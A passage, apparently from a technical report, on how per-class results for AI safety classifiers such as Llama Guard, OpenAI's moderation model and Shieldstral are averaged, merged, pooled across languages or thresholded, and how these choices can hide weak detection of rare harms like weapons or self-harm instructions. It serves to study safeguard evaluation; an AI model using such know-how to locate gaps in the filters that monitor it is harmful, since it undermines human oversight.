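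A developer who sees the results before choosing an average can therefore choose the higher one, which is the micro average for the invented classifier and the macro average for Llama Guard 4 on this benchmark. Either figure would be true, and the developer could give a good reason for reporting it. Readers have some protection if the developer publishes both averages or commits to one before the test.

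### One failing class among many

Even when the macro average is the lower of the two, it can conceal a complete failure on one class, and the more classes there are, the less that failure lowers the average. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 95% on every class except one, where it catches nothing. Its macro recall is 71.25% with four classes, which is low enough to worry a buyer, but 83.1% with eight and 88.2% with 14. A buyer who sees only the 14-class figure can't tell this classifier from one that catches 88.2% of every class.

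*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, gives a milder example with 100 items in three classes. The classifier gets 80 items right, so micro recall is 80.0%. Macro recall is 74.4%, and the weakest class has a recall of 50.0%. The guide concludes that the macro average makes the imbalance easier to see, but that readers still need the class results to find the errors. The gap of 5.6 points between the averages suggests a problem, but doesn't identify the class or show how bad the problem is. A small gap doesn't rule out a problem either, because a failing class of average size doesn't affect the gap.

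Two models can also have nearly the same macro average but different scores on individual classes. In the tests by da Cruz Filho and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had a macro F1 of 0.556 over seven classes, and the 1-billion-parameter version had 0.545. On physical harm, the class that includes weapons instructions, the larger model scored 0.775 and the smaller one 0.610. The smaller model scored higher on three other classes, which offset about two thirds of its losses in the average. Someone who saw only the macro averages might conclude that the smaller model is almost as good and much cheaper to run, without learning that it does worse on physical harm.

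Opitz gives an example from a 2017 contest in which 37 systems classified tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The organizers ranked them by macro recall. One of the two joint winners had class recalls of 87.8, 51.4 and 65.2%, averaging 68.1%. The fifth-placed system had recalls of 69.8, 64.0 and 66.8%, averaging 66.9%. The winner ranked higher because its very high recall on one class more than made up for its low recall on another. That may be acceptable for tweets, but a crisis service would be unlikely to accept it if the class with 51.4% recall were self-harm.

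Opitz suggests two other means for cases where every class matters. The geometric mean is the C-th root of the product of the C class recalls, and the harmonic mean is C divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Both give more weight to low values, and both put the fifth-placed system ahead of that winner. On the invented test, the geometric mean of the recalls is 62.6% and the harmonic mean is 55.8%, compared with a plain mean of 68.75%. Both fall to zero if the recall of any class does, even with 14 classes. That makes them better than the macro average at revealing a failing class, but a buyer who sees a zero still can't tell which class caused it. Reporting the name and recall of the worst class gives the buyer that information and takes up no more space.

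### Two formulas called macro F1

The table at the start of this section defines macro F1 as the mean of the class F1s. Some researchers use the same name for a different formula. They average precision and recall separately over the classes, then compute F1 from those two means. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found both formulas in published work and compared them.

These averages can differ widely. Suppose a classifier has to sort 110 harmful messages into two classes, 100 threats and ten messages about self-harm. It labels all ten self-harm messages correctly, but it labels only ten of the threats correctly and the other 90 as self-harm.

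| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 100% | 10% | 18.2% |
| Self-harm | 10% | 100% | 18.2% |
| Mean of the two classes | 55% | 55% | 18.2% |

The mean of the class F1s is 18.2%. The other formula first averages precision and recall separately across the classes, which gives 55% for each and therefore a macro F1 of 55%. That figure is badly misleading, because the classifier labeled 20 of the 110 messages correctly, or 18.2%. Neither class has both good precision and good recall, but the separate averaging lets the perfect precision on threats make up for the poor precision on self-harm.

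Opitz and Burst proved that the F1 of the means is never lower than the mean of the F1s. The gap can get arbitrarily close to 0.5, or 50 percentage points, when the number of classes is even, and the limit is slightly lower when it is odd. The two formulas agree when precision equals recall in every class, which is why the invented test gives 68.75% under both. The gap is large when some classes have high precision and low recall and others have the reverse.

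Most gaps are much smaller. In one set of simulations by Opitz and Burst with moderately uneven classes, the formulas differed by up to about two percentage points. The three-class example in *Model validation in machine learning* has a mean precision of 80.1% and a mean recall of 74.4%, so the second formula would give 77.1%. The guide reports 75.7%, the mean of the class F1s.

A difference of one or two points can still decide which model comes first in a close ranking. Opitz and Burst also give an example in which a change raised the F1 of the means from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowered the mean of the F1s from 0.49 to 0.48. A moderation team could deliberately create the conditions for a large gap between the two scores by flagging self-harm at the slightest suspicion and insults only when the classifier is nearly certain. That policy may be sensible, but the F1 of the means would reward the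 team just as much for flagging insults at the slightest suspicion and self-harm only when the classifier is nearly certain.

Opitz and Burst recommend the mean of the class F1s and ask researchers to at least state which formula they used. Five years later, Opitz checked how well researchers justify and describe their metrics in 42 papers, each on a classification contest in SemEval, the annual language-processing series that also ran the tweet contest. Macro F1 was the most common metric. Only ten of the papers gave a formula. Thirty-one gave no argument for their choice of metric or relied on a stock phrase such as "As is standard", six gave a weak argument, typically that the classes were of unequal size, and about five gave a sensible one.

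Unequal class sizes are a weak argument for choosing a particular average because they don't determine what the average should reflect. A forum and a crisis service may face the same uneven mix of harms but need different averages. Omitting the formula has also caused problems in practice. Opitz quotes a team in a 2023 contest that trained and checked its system with one macro F1 formula, unaware that the organizers were scoring it with the other.

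The survey covers language-processing contests in general, so it does not show how often reports on safety classifiers have the same fault. But defining the score is part of a contest organizer's job, while a company that publishes results for its own product has less outside pressure to define the score it reports.

### What "macro" averages over

Knowing which formula a report used may not tell a reader what the developers averaged. In a report on a safety classifier, "macro F1" can mean at least three things: the mean F1 over harm classes, over the labels "safe" and "unsafe", or over test datasets. Only the first directly uses the scores for each harm class.

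In the invented test, macro F1 over the four harm classes is 68.75%. If the classifier only has to separate safe from unsafe items, its F1 is 92.2% for the unsafe label and 99.1% for the safe one, again assuming that the false alarms fell on 78 different items. A company could average those two and advertise a macro F1 of 95.7% for a classifier that catches three of ten requests for weapons instructions. A buyer who has learned that macro averages give rare classes the same weight as common ones might even find the word "macro" reassuring. But the rare class here is "unsafe", which combines all the harms into one label.

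Mo and colleagues avoid the confusion by naming each score separately. For the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen Guard, without further training, they report an "unsafe F1" of 79.0%, a micro F1 over harm classes of 31.1% and a macro F1 over harm classes of 21.5%. The model detected harmful conversations fairly well but was poor at assigning them to GuardZoo's harm classes. Much of the problem was that it hadn't learned those classes, since training on the benchmark raised its macro F1 to 69.9%.

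The choice between these scores can also change which model looks best. Before any further training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen Guard had a higher unsafe F1 than the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, 80.2% to 75.6%, but ShieldGemma led 40.8% to 26.6% on macro F1 over harm classes. Unsafe F1 would matter more to a company that blocks all harmful content in the same way, while a company that sends self-harm to a crisis team and fraud to its lawyers would need macro F1.

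The wording of two other papers shows how the meaning of "macro" can become unclear. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) tests its guardrail on several public datasets, using a separate F1 for each dataset and a plain mean of those scores. It calls these "F1 scores" and does not describe them as macro averages. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) states that all its benchmark results are "macroaveraged F1", following the protocol that WildGuard established. The GLiGuard guardrail can also sort harmful text into 14 categories, so a reader might well take its macro F1 of 87.7% on prompts for an average over those categories.

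The macro F1 is the mean of five scores, one for each dataset: 69.0, 85.2, 97.7, 99.0 and 87.5%. Each score measures only how well the model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The five scores cannot all be the usual means over the labels "safe" and "unsafe", because the 99.0% is for HarmBench, which contains only harmful prompts. Without safe prompts, the F1 for the safe label is either zero or undefined. If it counted as zero, the mean of the two labels could not exceed 50%. So the 99.0% must be the F1 for the unsafe label alone, and "macro" most plausibly refers to the averaging over datasets. Readers can work this out because Zaratiana and colleagues report the score for every dataset, but they do not report benchmark scores for the 14 harm categories.

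Averaging over datasets has a good reason behind it. Artificial Analysis used it in its benchmark of guardrails, which ran every model on 7,232 prompts from three sources:

| Dataset | Prompts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | Real prompts from users of a public chatbot, about 7% of them toxic |
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | Prompts from language models and human writers |
| XSTest | 450 | 250 safe prompts with words that often appear in unsafe requests, and 200 unsafe prompts |

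Artificial Analysis gave each of its three datasets a third of the weight in its headline F1 so that the largest would not dominate. If it had pooled the prompts instead, ToxicChat would have supplied 70% of them, and a guardrail could have done badly on XSTest's deliberately misleading prompts without lowering its score much. Equal weighting makes the headline F1 a reasonable measure of how well a model handles three different kinds of test.

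*Gate AI* (2026), a report of security benchmark results, also uses "macro" for a mean over source datasets and "micro" for the pooled result. It gives both and treats a large gap between them as a reason to examine the individual sources.

A mean over datasets can hide a low score on one dataset, just as a mean over classes can hide a low score on one class. In tests by Rao and colleagues, OpenAI's then-current moderation service had an average F1 of 41.8% on prompts across five datasets, with scores ranging from 9.6% on HarmBench to 79.0% on a dataset OpenAI had released. If they had included only that dataset and one or two like it, the service would have looked like one of the better options.

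Giving datasets equal weight also doesn't reveal failures on rare harm classes. If each of three datasets contains a few requests for weapons instructions among hundreds of other prompts, a guardrail can miss every one of them and still have a high F1 on all three datasets, and therefore a high average.

A paper can explain its averaging in a few words. *RePolicy* (2026), which tests safeguards for AI agents, defines its metric as F1 for the unsafe class, "not accuracy or an average over both classes", and specifies that each of its six benchmarks contributes one sixth of the overall score. These two statements make it clear that the figure is not an average over harm classes.

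Artificial Analysis states in its method notes that it reduced every model's output to "safe" or "unsafe". Its charts let readers compare results by dataset but not by type of harm. A children's charity that wants to follow the company's advice to look first at recall on the harms that matter to it would have to run its own test.

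## Classes left out, merged or scored as one

The averages in the previous section included all of the classifier's classes, but developers can also report results without showing how the classifier performed on each class. They can give only a total, name only some of the classes, merge a class into a larger one, score every item as just safe or unsafe, or pool several languages.

The invented classifier has an F1 of 95% on harassment, 90% on sexual content, 60% on self-harm instructions and 30% on weapons instructions. All the figures below come from the same classifier and test.

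| What the developers report | F1 |
|---|---|
| Macro average of all four classes | 68.75% |
| Macro average after merging self-harm and weapons into "dangerous instructions" | 79.7% |
| Macro average after merging weapons and harassment into "abuse and violence" | 81.4% |
| One score for safe or unsafe | 92.2% |
| Macro average of harassment and sexual content only | 92.5% |

Leaving out the two weakest classes raises the macro average by almost 24 points. The micro average would rise only from 92.2% to 94.2%, because those classes contain 50 of the 1,000 harmful items. The macro average gives small classes as much weight as large ones, so developers who use it have the most to gain from dropping small classes with low scores.

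The effect of merging a class depends on which class it is merged with. Merging weapons instructions with self-harm gives an F1 of 54%, which would still worry a buyer. If weapons instructions are merged with harassment instead, the F1 is 94.2%, and there is no sign of a problem in the results.

Some omissions are harmless because the developers declare them. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues excluded 441 of their 6,802 test prompts because the labels fit none of their seven classes. They report the number and the reasons, and they list elections among the subjects their classifier does not cover, so readers know that its macro F1 does not apply to election misinformation.

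### OpenAI's moderation model

OpenAI released its current moderation model, omni-moderation, in September 2024. The announcement, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), focused on performance across languages. On an internal test in 40 languages, the model did 42% better than its predecessor and improved in 98% of the languages, presumably 39 of the 40. For languages with little training text, such as Khmer and Swati, the gain was 70%. The largest gains were in Telugu (6.4 times), Bengali (5.6 times) and Marathi (4.6 times). A chart compared the two models' weighted AUPRC by language.

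A developer can't tell from a ratio such as "6.4 times" how well the model works in Telugu. If the ratio refers to AUPRC, which cannot exceed 1, the old model scored at most 0.156 and must have been nearly useless in Telugu. The score might have risen from 0.05 to 0.32, which is still poor, or from 0.15 to 0.96, which is excellent. A language that started at 0.80 could improve by a factor of 1.25 at most, so the languages listed with the largest gains are those that started with the worst scores. The chart shows how well the model works in individual languages, but the text of the announcement gives only the ratios.

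The announcement gave no score for any class of harm, though it mentioned hate, violence and self-harm as examples of what the model detects. It also introduced two classes, one for advice on wrongdoing ("illicit") and one for wrongdoing that involves violence. Developers had no earlier results for these two, so they had particular reason to want scores.

OpenAI's developer document, dated June 2, 2026, gives the AUPRC on text for all 13 classes. Seven of these classes are each a narrower version of one of the other six.

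| Broad class | AUPRC | Narrower class | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.950 | Involving minors | 0.872 |
| Violence | 0.875 | Graphic violence | 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Statements of intent | 0.826 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Instructions | 0.673 |
| Harassment | 0.832 | Threatening harassment | 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | Threatening hate | 0.711 |
| Illicit advice | 0.747 | Involving violence | 0.725 |

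The narrower class scores lower in every pair, and it is usually the more dangerous one. The six broad classes average 0.839, and the seven narrower ones average 0.752. If OpenAI had listed only the broad classes, the lowest score in the table would have been 0.747, and developers would not have seen the scores of 0.637 for threatening harassment and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. Part of the gap may come from the metric, since AUPRC tends to be lower for a class that makes up less of the test.

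According to the document, OpenAI ran these tests when it released the model in September 2024. It does not appear to have published any per-class results in the 20 months between the release and the document. A developer who chose the model in 2025 for a mental health app could have read about its progress in 40 languages without learning that self-harm instructions were among its weakest classes. Nothing suggests that OpenAI held the results back on purpose. The announcement was about an upgrade, and the model had improved most in its multilingual performance. The service is also free, so developers could run their own tests, though few small teams have labeled self-harm instructions to test with.

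The 2026 document is a clear improvement, but it does not list the number of test examples in each class. Six of the classes also accept images, but neither document gives a detection score for images. OpenAI has published results by language and by class, but not for any of the 520 combinations of 13 classes and 40 languages. A helpline in Hyderabad, for example, would care about the result for self-harm instructions in Telugu.

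### A score for getting every policy right

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard models apply policies written by the user, so each policy serves as a class. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tests models with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters.

In the main internal test, OpenAI gave the models several policies at a time and counted a model as correct on a text only if its verdict matched the reference label under every policy. This measure is called exact-match accuracy. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger general model, scored 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI classifier, scored 52.2%.

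It is impossible to work back from 46.3% to a result for any single policy. Suppose the test had 1,000 texts and five policies, and the model got 463 texts completely right. Here are three of the many ways in which it could have failed on the other 537:

| Where the errors fall | Accuracy on the weapons policy | Accuracy on each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| All under the weapons policy | 46.3% | 100% |
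| Evenly across the policies, one per text | about 89% | about 89% |
| Under all five policies for each failed text | 46.3% | 46.3% |

A company that cares about weapons would accept the second model much more readily than the first, but the two have the same exact-match score.

The number of policies also matters, but OpenAI does not state it. If a model were equally accurate on every policy and its errors were independent, an exact-match score of 46.3% would mean an accuracy of 68% on each of two policies, 86% on each of five or 96% on each of 20. The score alone shows only that accuracy on each policy was at least 46.3%, because a text counts as an exact match only if the model classified it correctly under every policy. Even high accuracy on a policy doesn't imply high recall. If few texts break the weapons policy, a model that always answers "no violation" will be highly accurate on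 it but detect none of the violations.

Exact match is a harsh measure when a test contains many difficult texts, so it would be unfair to accuse OpenAI of choosing it to make the models look good. But it can also be lenient: on the invented test, where 9,000 of the 10,000 items are harmless, a classifier that misses seven of ten requests for weapons instructions still scores 98.4%.

OpenAI also tested the models on two public datasets. On its own moderation dataset from 2022, both sizes had an F1 of 82.9%. On ToxicChat, the collection of real chatbot prompts, the larger model scored 79.3% and the smaller one 79.9%. The report doesn't break down either result by class, though it could have for the 2022 dataset, which has a separate label for each class of harm.

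The report does have tables with rows such as "self-harm/instructions" and "illicit/violent", but they show how often the models avoided giving an unsafe answer when OpenAI used them as ordinary chatbots and sent them requests for forbidden content. In the harder of two such tests, the larger model scored 0.831 on self-harm instructions, and the smaller one scored 0.585 on nonviolent illicit requests. OpenAI says it does not recommend using the models as chatbots and ran these tests because anyone who downloads them could do so. Someone who searches the report for self-harm could easily mistake 0.831 for a detection rate, but a model that refuses to write self-harm instructions may still fail to recognize them in someone else's text.

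### Merged classes

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues grouped the 12 hazards of the AILuminate benchmark into seven classes. They merged some hazards, such as violence and weapons, because these share features that a classifier can learn together. They merged others, such as child sexual abuse and indiscriminate weapons, because there was too little public training data for separate classes. Child sexual abuse went into sexual content, along with sex crimes and ordinary explicit material. Indiscriminate weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) went into physical harm.

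These are two of the most serious harms a guardrail may need to detect. Under the paper's definition of sexual content, child abuse material is "always flagged at maximum severity", but there is no separate test result for it.

The merged scores are compatible with almost any result on these hazards. On the AILuminate prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.734 on sexual content. That class had 300 test prompts, and the sizes of the other classes suggest that about 100 came from each of its three hazards. An F1 of 0.734 requires a recall of at least 58%, or 174 prompts. The model could have reached that score while missing every prompt about child sexual abuse, because the other two hazards supplied about 200. For physical harm, where the F1 was 0.775, the same calculation shows that recall on weapons could be anywhere from about 27% to 100%. The published figures don't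 rule out the lowest values, though there is no reason to think they are the true ones.

The shortage of training data is a good reason to merge classes when building a model, but a weaker one when testing it. The AILuminate prompts carry separate hazard labels, so the team could have counted how many of the roughly 100 prompts about child sexual abuse the model flagged as sexual content. That would give a recall for the hazard, even though the model has no class for it. Precision is harder to measure, because a flag for sexual content doesn't show which of the three hazards the model detected. The team did publish the full mapping from hazards to classes, without which outsiders could not tell which hazards were merged.

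Mergers are also common in the classes a product offers. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guardrail with nine classes. Its "violent" class covers instructions for making weapons as well as depictions of violence, and "unethical acts" covers hate speech, insults, threats, defamation and extremism, among other things. A forum could therefore get an excellent result for "unethical acts" without knowing whether the model can detect threats. The guardrail also has no separate class for child sexual abuse.

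A merged class can even score lower than all of its parts. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a guardrail from the French company Mistral AI that answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it promotes violence. They tested it with questions at three levels of detail, the narrowest of which had 52 categories. The F1 was 90.8% for genocide and 91.9% for violent threats, but only 72.6% for "mass violence", the category that contains both, so a buyer can't calculate a merged class's score by averaging the scores of its parts. For each question, the test included harmful texts from a neighboring category, for which the right answer was "no". Mass violence may be harder to tell apart from its neighbors, which include weapons and direct violence, than genocide is from violent threats.

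### Safe or unsafe

Many tests reduce a classifier's output to one verdict per item. When the classifier returns a score for each class, the usual way is to take the highest one. Inan and colleagues write the rule as

score of item *i* = max over classes *c* of (score of item *i* for class *c*)

The test then counts an item as caught if this score reaches the threshold. If all classes have the same threshold, this is the same as flagging an item when any class is flagged, which is how OpenAI's moderation service sets its overall flag.

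The rule uses the highest score and ignores which class produced it. Suppose someone asks for help building a bomb and insults the chatbot in the same message. The classifier scores the message 0.90 for harassment and 0.10 for weapons instructions. The test counts the harmful request as caught, even though the 0.90 came from the insult.

In a variation on the invented test, five of the seven weapons requests that the classifier missed also contain abuse, and it flags them as harassment. Under the highest-score rule, eight of the ten weapons requests now count as caught, instead of three. But the classifier would probably catch only about three of ten weapons requests that contained no abuse. Any test that divides a safe-or-unsafe result by class has this problem, including Harsh and colleagues' study of 14 guard models. The gap can be large in practice, and was 12.5 percentage points for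 sexual requests in the Iris test.

The rule suits a company that blocks all harmful content in the same way. Inan and colleagues had another good reason to use it, because a single verdict let them compare Llama Guard with OpenAI's and Google's moderation services, whose classes did not match those in their test. They state that they did not check whether the class was correct.

They also published a separate score for each of their six classes. To calculate each score, they gave Llama Guard only that category and counted a flag as wrong if the item belonged to another kind of harm.

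| AUPRC of the first Llama Guard | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe, all classes together | 0.945 | 0.953 |
| Controlled substances | 0.944 | 0.922 |
| Criminal planning | 0.927 | 0.933 |
| Violence and hate | 0.857 | 0.835 |
| Self-harm | 0.842 | 0.943 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 0.798 | 0.716 |
| Sexual content | 0.692 | 0.787 |

The combined score is higher than the score of every single class, for both prompts and responses. Unlike an average of the class scores, it can exceed all of them because it measures an easier task, in which confusing one harm with another does not count as an error. Harmful items also make up a larger share of the combined test, which tends to raise AUPRC. A reader who took 0.945 as a rough guide to each class would overestimate the result for sexual content by a quarter of the scale. Readers can avoid that mistake by checking the per-class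 scores in the table, although some of these are based on very few examples.

Inan and colleagues made the class test easier for the two services in the comparison by removing items with other kinds of harm instead of counting flags on them as errors. They warn that this can make results look too good. Even so, OpenAI's service scored only 0.035 on prompts about guns and illegal weapons, a policy mismatch, since it had no class for weapons at the time. Its score of 0.764 on the safe-or-unsafe test does not show that it barely detected one of the six harms.

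Da Cruz Filho and colleagues also report both how often models block harmful prompts and how well they name the class of harm. Over the whole benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 blocked 73.6% of harmful prompts, while DistilBERT, a much smaller model, blocked 77.1%. Llama Guard 3 scored higher at naming the right class on the AILuminate prompts, with a macro F1 of 0.556 to DistilBERT's 0.500. DistilBERT also raised about twice as many false alarms, so a company would need all three results to choose between the models.

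### Pooled languages

A classifier's performance can vary as much between languages as between classes. The Qwen team tested several guardrails on RTP-LX, a set of toxic and harmless prompts in many languages. The table shows F1 scores for four of these guardrails, with Qwen Guard in its stricter mode.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Indonesian | 30 other languages | Mean of all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
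| Qwen Guard (8B) | 92.1% | 90.6% | 88.4% | 75.3% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| WildGuard | 93.9% | 80.6% | 17.3% | 41.5% | 37.5% | 43.9% |
| NemoGuard | 95.4% | 77.4% | 21.1% | 34.9% | 35.7% | 42.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 37.6% | 35.1% | 44.4% | 40.7% | 42.7% | 41.7% |

WildGuard did slightly better than Qwen Guard in English but was close to useless in Arabic. A company that tested it only in English and then opened its service to Arabic speakers would lose most of the classifier's protection without any change in the published score.

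The means in the last column can also mislead. WildGuard, NVIDIA's NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have means within about two points of each other, but the first two are excellent in English, where Llama Guard 4 is poor, and Llama Guard 4 is the best of the three in Arabic. An English-speaking forum that relied on the mean could choose a poor classifier, and an Arabic-speaking forum that relied on the English results would reject the best one.

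Even this unusually detailed table pools 30 languages in one column. Qwen Guard's 83.9% could come from 30 similar scores, or from 29 languages at about 86% and one at 20%. The model supports 119 languages and dialects, and the test covers at most 40 of them.

Calvi and colleagues use a similar layout for Shieldstral, with ten named languages and a column for the rest. On prompts from two multilingual tests, the F1 was 91.4% in English, 77.9% in Arabic and 55.5% in Indonesian. On Indonesian responses it was 94.1%, so a guardrail can do poorly on prompts in a language but well on responses in it. Calvi and colleagues describe Arabic and Indonesian prompts as weaknesses in the text beside the table, but the introduction gives only an average F1 of 84.9% on text.

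None of these tables breaks down a language's results by class of harm. An F1 of 88.4% in Arabic is an average over whatever harms the Arabic prompts contain, so it can hide poor performance on one class, as an English average can.

### What other model reports break out

The model card for Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, which describes the model, its intended uses and its test results, lists 14 classes. On Meta's internal English test, the model had an F1 of 0.939 and a false positive rate of 4.0% across all classes combined. The card also gives separate F1 scores for seven other languages, from 0.834 in Thai to 0.943 in French.

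Only one of the 14 classes has its own score: code interpreter abuse, which covers attempts to misuse a chatbot's ability to run programs, had an F1 of 0.885. Classes without their own score include child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm. Meta warns that defamation, intellectual property and elections can require up-to-date factual knowledge, and it recommends more complex systems for customers who are especially sensitive to these harms. This warning is less useful than scores would be, but buyers can use it to identify classes they should test.

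NVIDIA's two recent cards give less detail by class. *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3 Overview* (2025) lists 23 classes and nine languages and gives five results, one per benchmark, ranging from 66.97 to 95.36. The results table doesn't name the metric. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) has many more results, including false positive rates on three sets of harmless images and scores for customers' own policies in fields such as finance and tax. The model can classify the type of harm it detects, but the card doesn't show how often the classification is correct or how much of each type the model misses.

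IBM's documentation for Granite Guardian 3.3 defines each risk the model checks for, including violence, profanity, sexual content and social bias, but gives no detection results for any of them. Its only performance claim is a top-three place on LLM-AggreFact, a leaderboard for checking whether statements are supported by a source document. Granite Guardian is also meant to do this, but the task has little to do with detecting harmful content. According to the documentation, IBM trained and tested the model only in English. IBM has since released version 4.1, so these gaps may not apply to its latest model.

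Mistral AI has published results for Shieldstral at three levels of detail. Its announcement groups them under four headings. The model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, gives an F1 for each benchmark and notes that reliability varies across languages and domains. An appendix to the technical report gives the F1 for the narrow categories, including 93.6% for weapons of mass destruction, 91.1% for suicide promotion, 89.9% for child sexual abuse material and 77.9% for identity deception. A developer who downloads the model will see the card first, which has none of the per-category figures.

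In the technical report, each category's test consists of texts that fit the category and texts that fit a neighboring one, all written by language models. A high score for weapons of mass destruction therefore means that the classifier can tell texts about them from texts about conventional weapons, but it doesn't show whether the classifier would flag a harmless chemistry question.

The Qwen team also tested whether its model identifies the right type of harm. It collected unsafe prompts and responses, labeled them by hand and published a table of the class that the 4-billion-parameter model assigned to each. The team reports strong results except on copyright, where it attributes the weakness to how rare the class is. Rarity may not be the whole explanation, but a company worried about copyright now knows to look further. Because the test contains only unsafe items, it can't measure how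 often the model wrongly assigns harmless text to a particular harm class.

| Model | Source | Classes | Results by class | Results by language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Inan and colleagues | 6 | AUPRC for all six | English only |
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | 14 | F1 for one | Eight languages |
| omni-moderation | OpenAI | 13 | AUPRC for all 13, text only | Chart in the 2024 announcement |
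| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | OpenAI | Written by the user | None for classification | None for classification |
| Qwen Guard | Qwen team | 9 | Chosen class for unsafe items | Ten, others pooled |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | NVIDIA | 23 | None | Benchmark totals |
| Nemotron 3.5 | NVIDIA | NVIDIA's Aegis list | None | Benchmark totals |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | IBM | Predefined risks or the user's own | None | English only |
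| Shieldstral | Calvi and colleagues | Written by the user | F1 by category, in an appendix | Ten, others pooled |

Nine documents are too few to estimate how common each practice is, and some of the cards link to papers that may contain more results. But the table shows that documents listing many classes don't necessarily report detailed results. NVIDIA's card with 23 classes has no class scores, while the first Llama Guard paper has scores for all six of its classes. Reporting hasn't steadily improved either, since Meta published a complete class table in 2023 but only one class score on the Llama Guard 3 card.

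When developers don't publish per-class results, their competitors sometimes do. The Shieldstral appendix covers nine other guardrails. It gives Nemotron 3.5 an F1 of 96.5% on child sexual abuse material and 65.3% on erotic content. The 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored 96.6% on weapons of mass destruction and 74.7% on bullying. A buyer would not have expected gaps that large from reading NVIDIA's card or OpenAI's report. The figures come from a competitor's test, built around the kind of question that Shieldstral was trained to answer, so the low scores are a reason for a buyer to run a test but are not conclusive.

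## Thresholds and the choice of operating point

Even a complete table of per-class results describes a classifier at only one threshold. In the invented test, the classifier caught three of ten requests for weapons instructions. With a lower threshold, it would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms. Recall therefore depends on both the model and the chosen threshold. If developers choose the threshold after seeing the test results, they can report a score that customers won't get when they use the classifier.

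Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, measured the trade-off for a filter that blocks dangerous biology requests by matching keywords. They tested it on 30 harmful and 30 safe prompts with a short keyword list, a longer hand-curated list, and a very long list combining every term. The counts below are calculated from the rates in the paper.

| Keyword list | Harmful prompts caught | Safe prompts flagged | Precision | F1 |
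|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 13 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 93% | 59% |
| Curated | 18 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 90% | 72% |
| Combined | 22 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 63% | 68% |

The abstract presents the curated list as the best balance and reports its precision, recall and false positive rate as well as its F1. "Best balance" here means highest F1, and F1 gives equal weight to a missed request about a pathogen and a blocked homework question. The curated list missed 12 of the 30 harmful prompts. A laboratory that cares mainly about misses might prefer the combined list, although it blocks 13 of 30 harmless prompts.

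Recall on its own can be just as misleading. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, Lakera Guard detected 95.3% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules, but it also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in the same style. On prompt injection, a related kind of attack, it detected 95.6% with a false positive rate of 14.4%, while PIGuard detected 92.1% with a false positive rate of 0.3%. Most businesses would choose PIGuard, even though it ranks second on detection rate.

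### One threshold for every class

Suppose the invented test used a threshold of 0.5 for every class, and the maker now tries 0.1. As before, each false alarm falls on a different harmless item.

| Class | Harmful items | Caught at 0.5 | False alarms at 0.5 | Caught at 0.1 | False alarms at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 800 | 760 | 40 | 792 | 2,000 |
| Sexual content | 150 | 135 | 15 | 147 | 700 |
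| Self-harm instructions | 40 | 24 | 16 | 37 | 120 |
| Weapons instructions | 10 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 60 |
| All four | 1,000 | 922 | 78 | 985 | 2,880 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier works well for harassment and badly for weapons. At 0.1, it catches nine of the ten weapons requests but flags 32% of all harmless items, mostly as harassment, so neither setting would suit a school. If the maker keeps 0.5 for harassment and sexual content and uses 0.1 for the other two classes, the classifier catches 37 of 40 requests for self-harm instructions and nine of ten for weapons instructions, with 235 false alarms, or 2.6% of the harmless items. Compared with using 0.5 for every class, this triples recall on weapons but raises overall recall only from 92.2% to 94.1%.

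The same score can mean different things for different classes because the scores come from different parts of a model, often trained on very different amounts of data. Son, Lew and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization*, point out that 0.42 might be a high enough threshold for one class and too low for another. Their method, developed at the video chat company Hyperconnect, searches for the thresholds that give the highest recall while keeping precision above a target. They suggest using the precision of human moderators as the minimum, so that automatic decisions are at least as precise as manual ones.

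Son and colleagues choose all the thresholds together because a platform often combines several scores in one rule. A children's service might remove an image if it contains a child and either a weapon or violence. The best threshold for "weapon" then depends on the threshold for "child".

When each class triggers its own flag, a developer can treat the classes one at a time. A common rule sets a false alarm budget for each class:

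threshold for class *c* = the value that maximizes recall on *c* while the false positive rate for *c* stays within its budget

Alternatively, the developer can start from costs. If *p* is the probability that an item is harmful, flagging it is worthwhile when *p* × (cost of a miss) is greater than (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm). The threshold is therefore

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

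The threshold should be 0.5 if a missed insult is as bad as one false alarm, and 0.01 if a missed weapons request is as bad as 99 false alarms. This reasoning justifies lower thresholds for critical classes, but only if a score of 0.01 means a 1% chance of harm.

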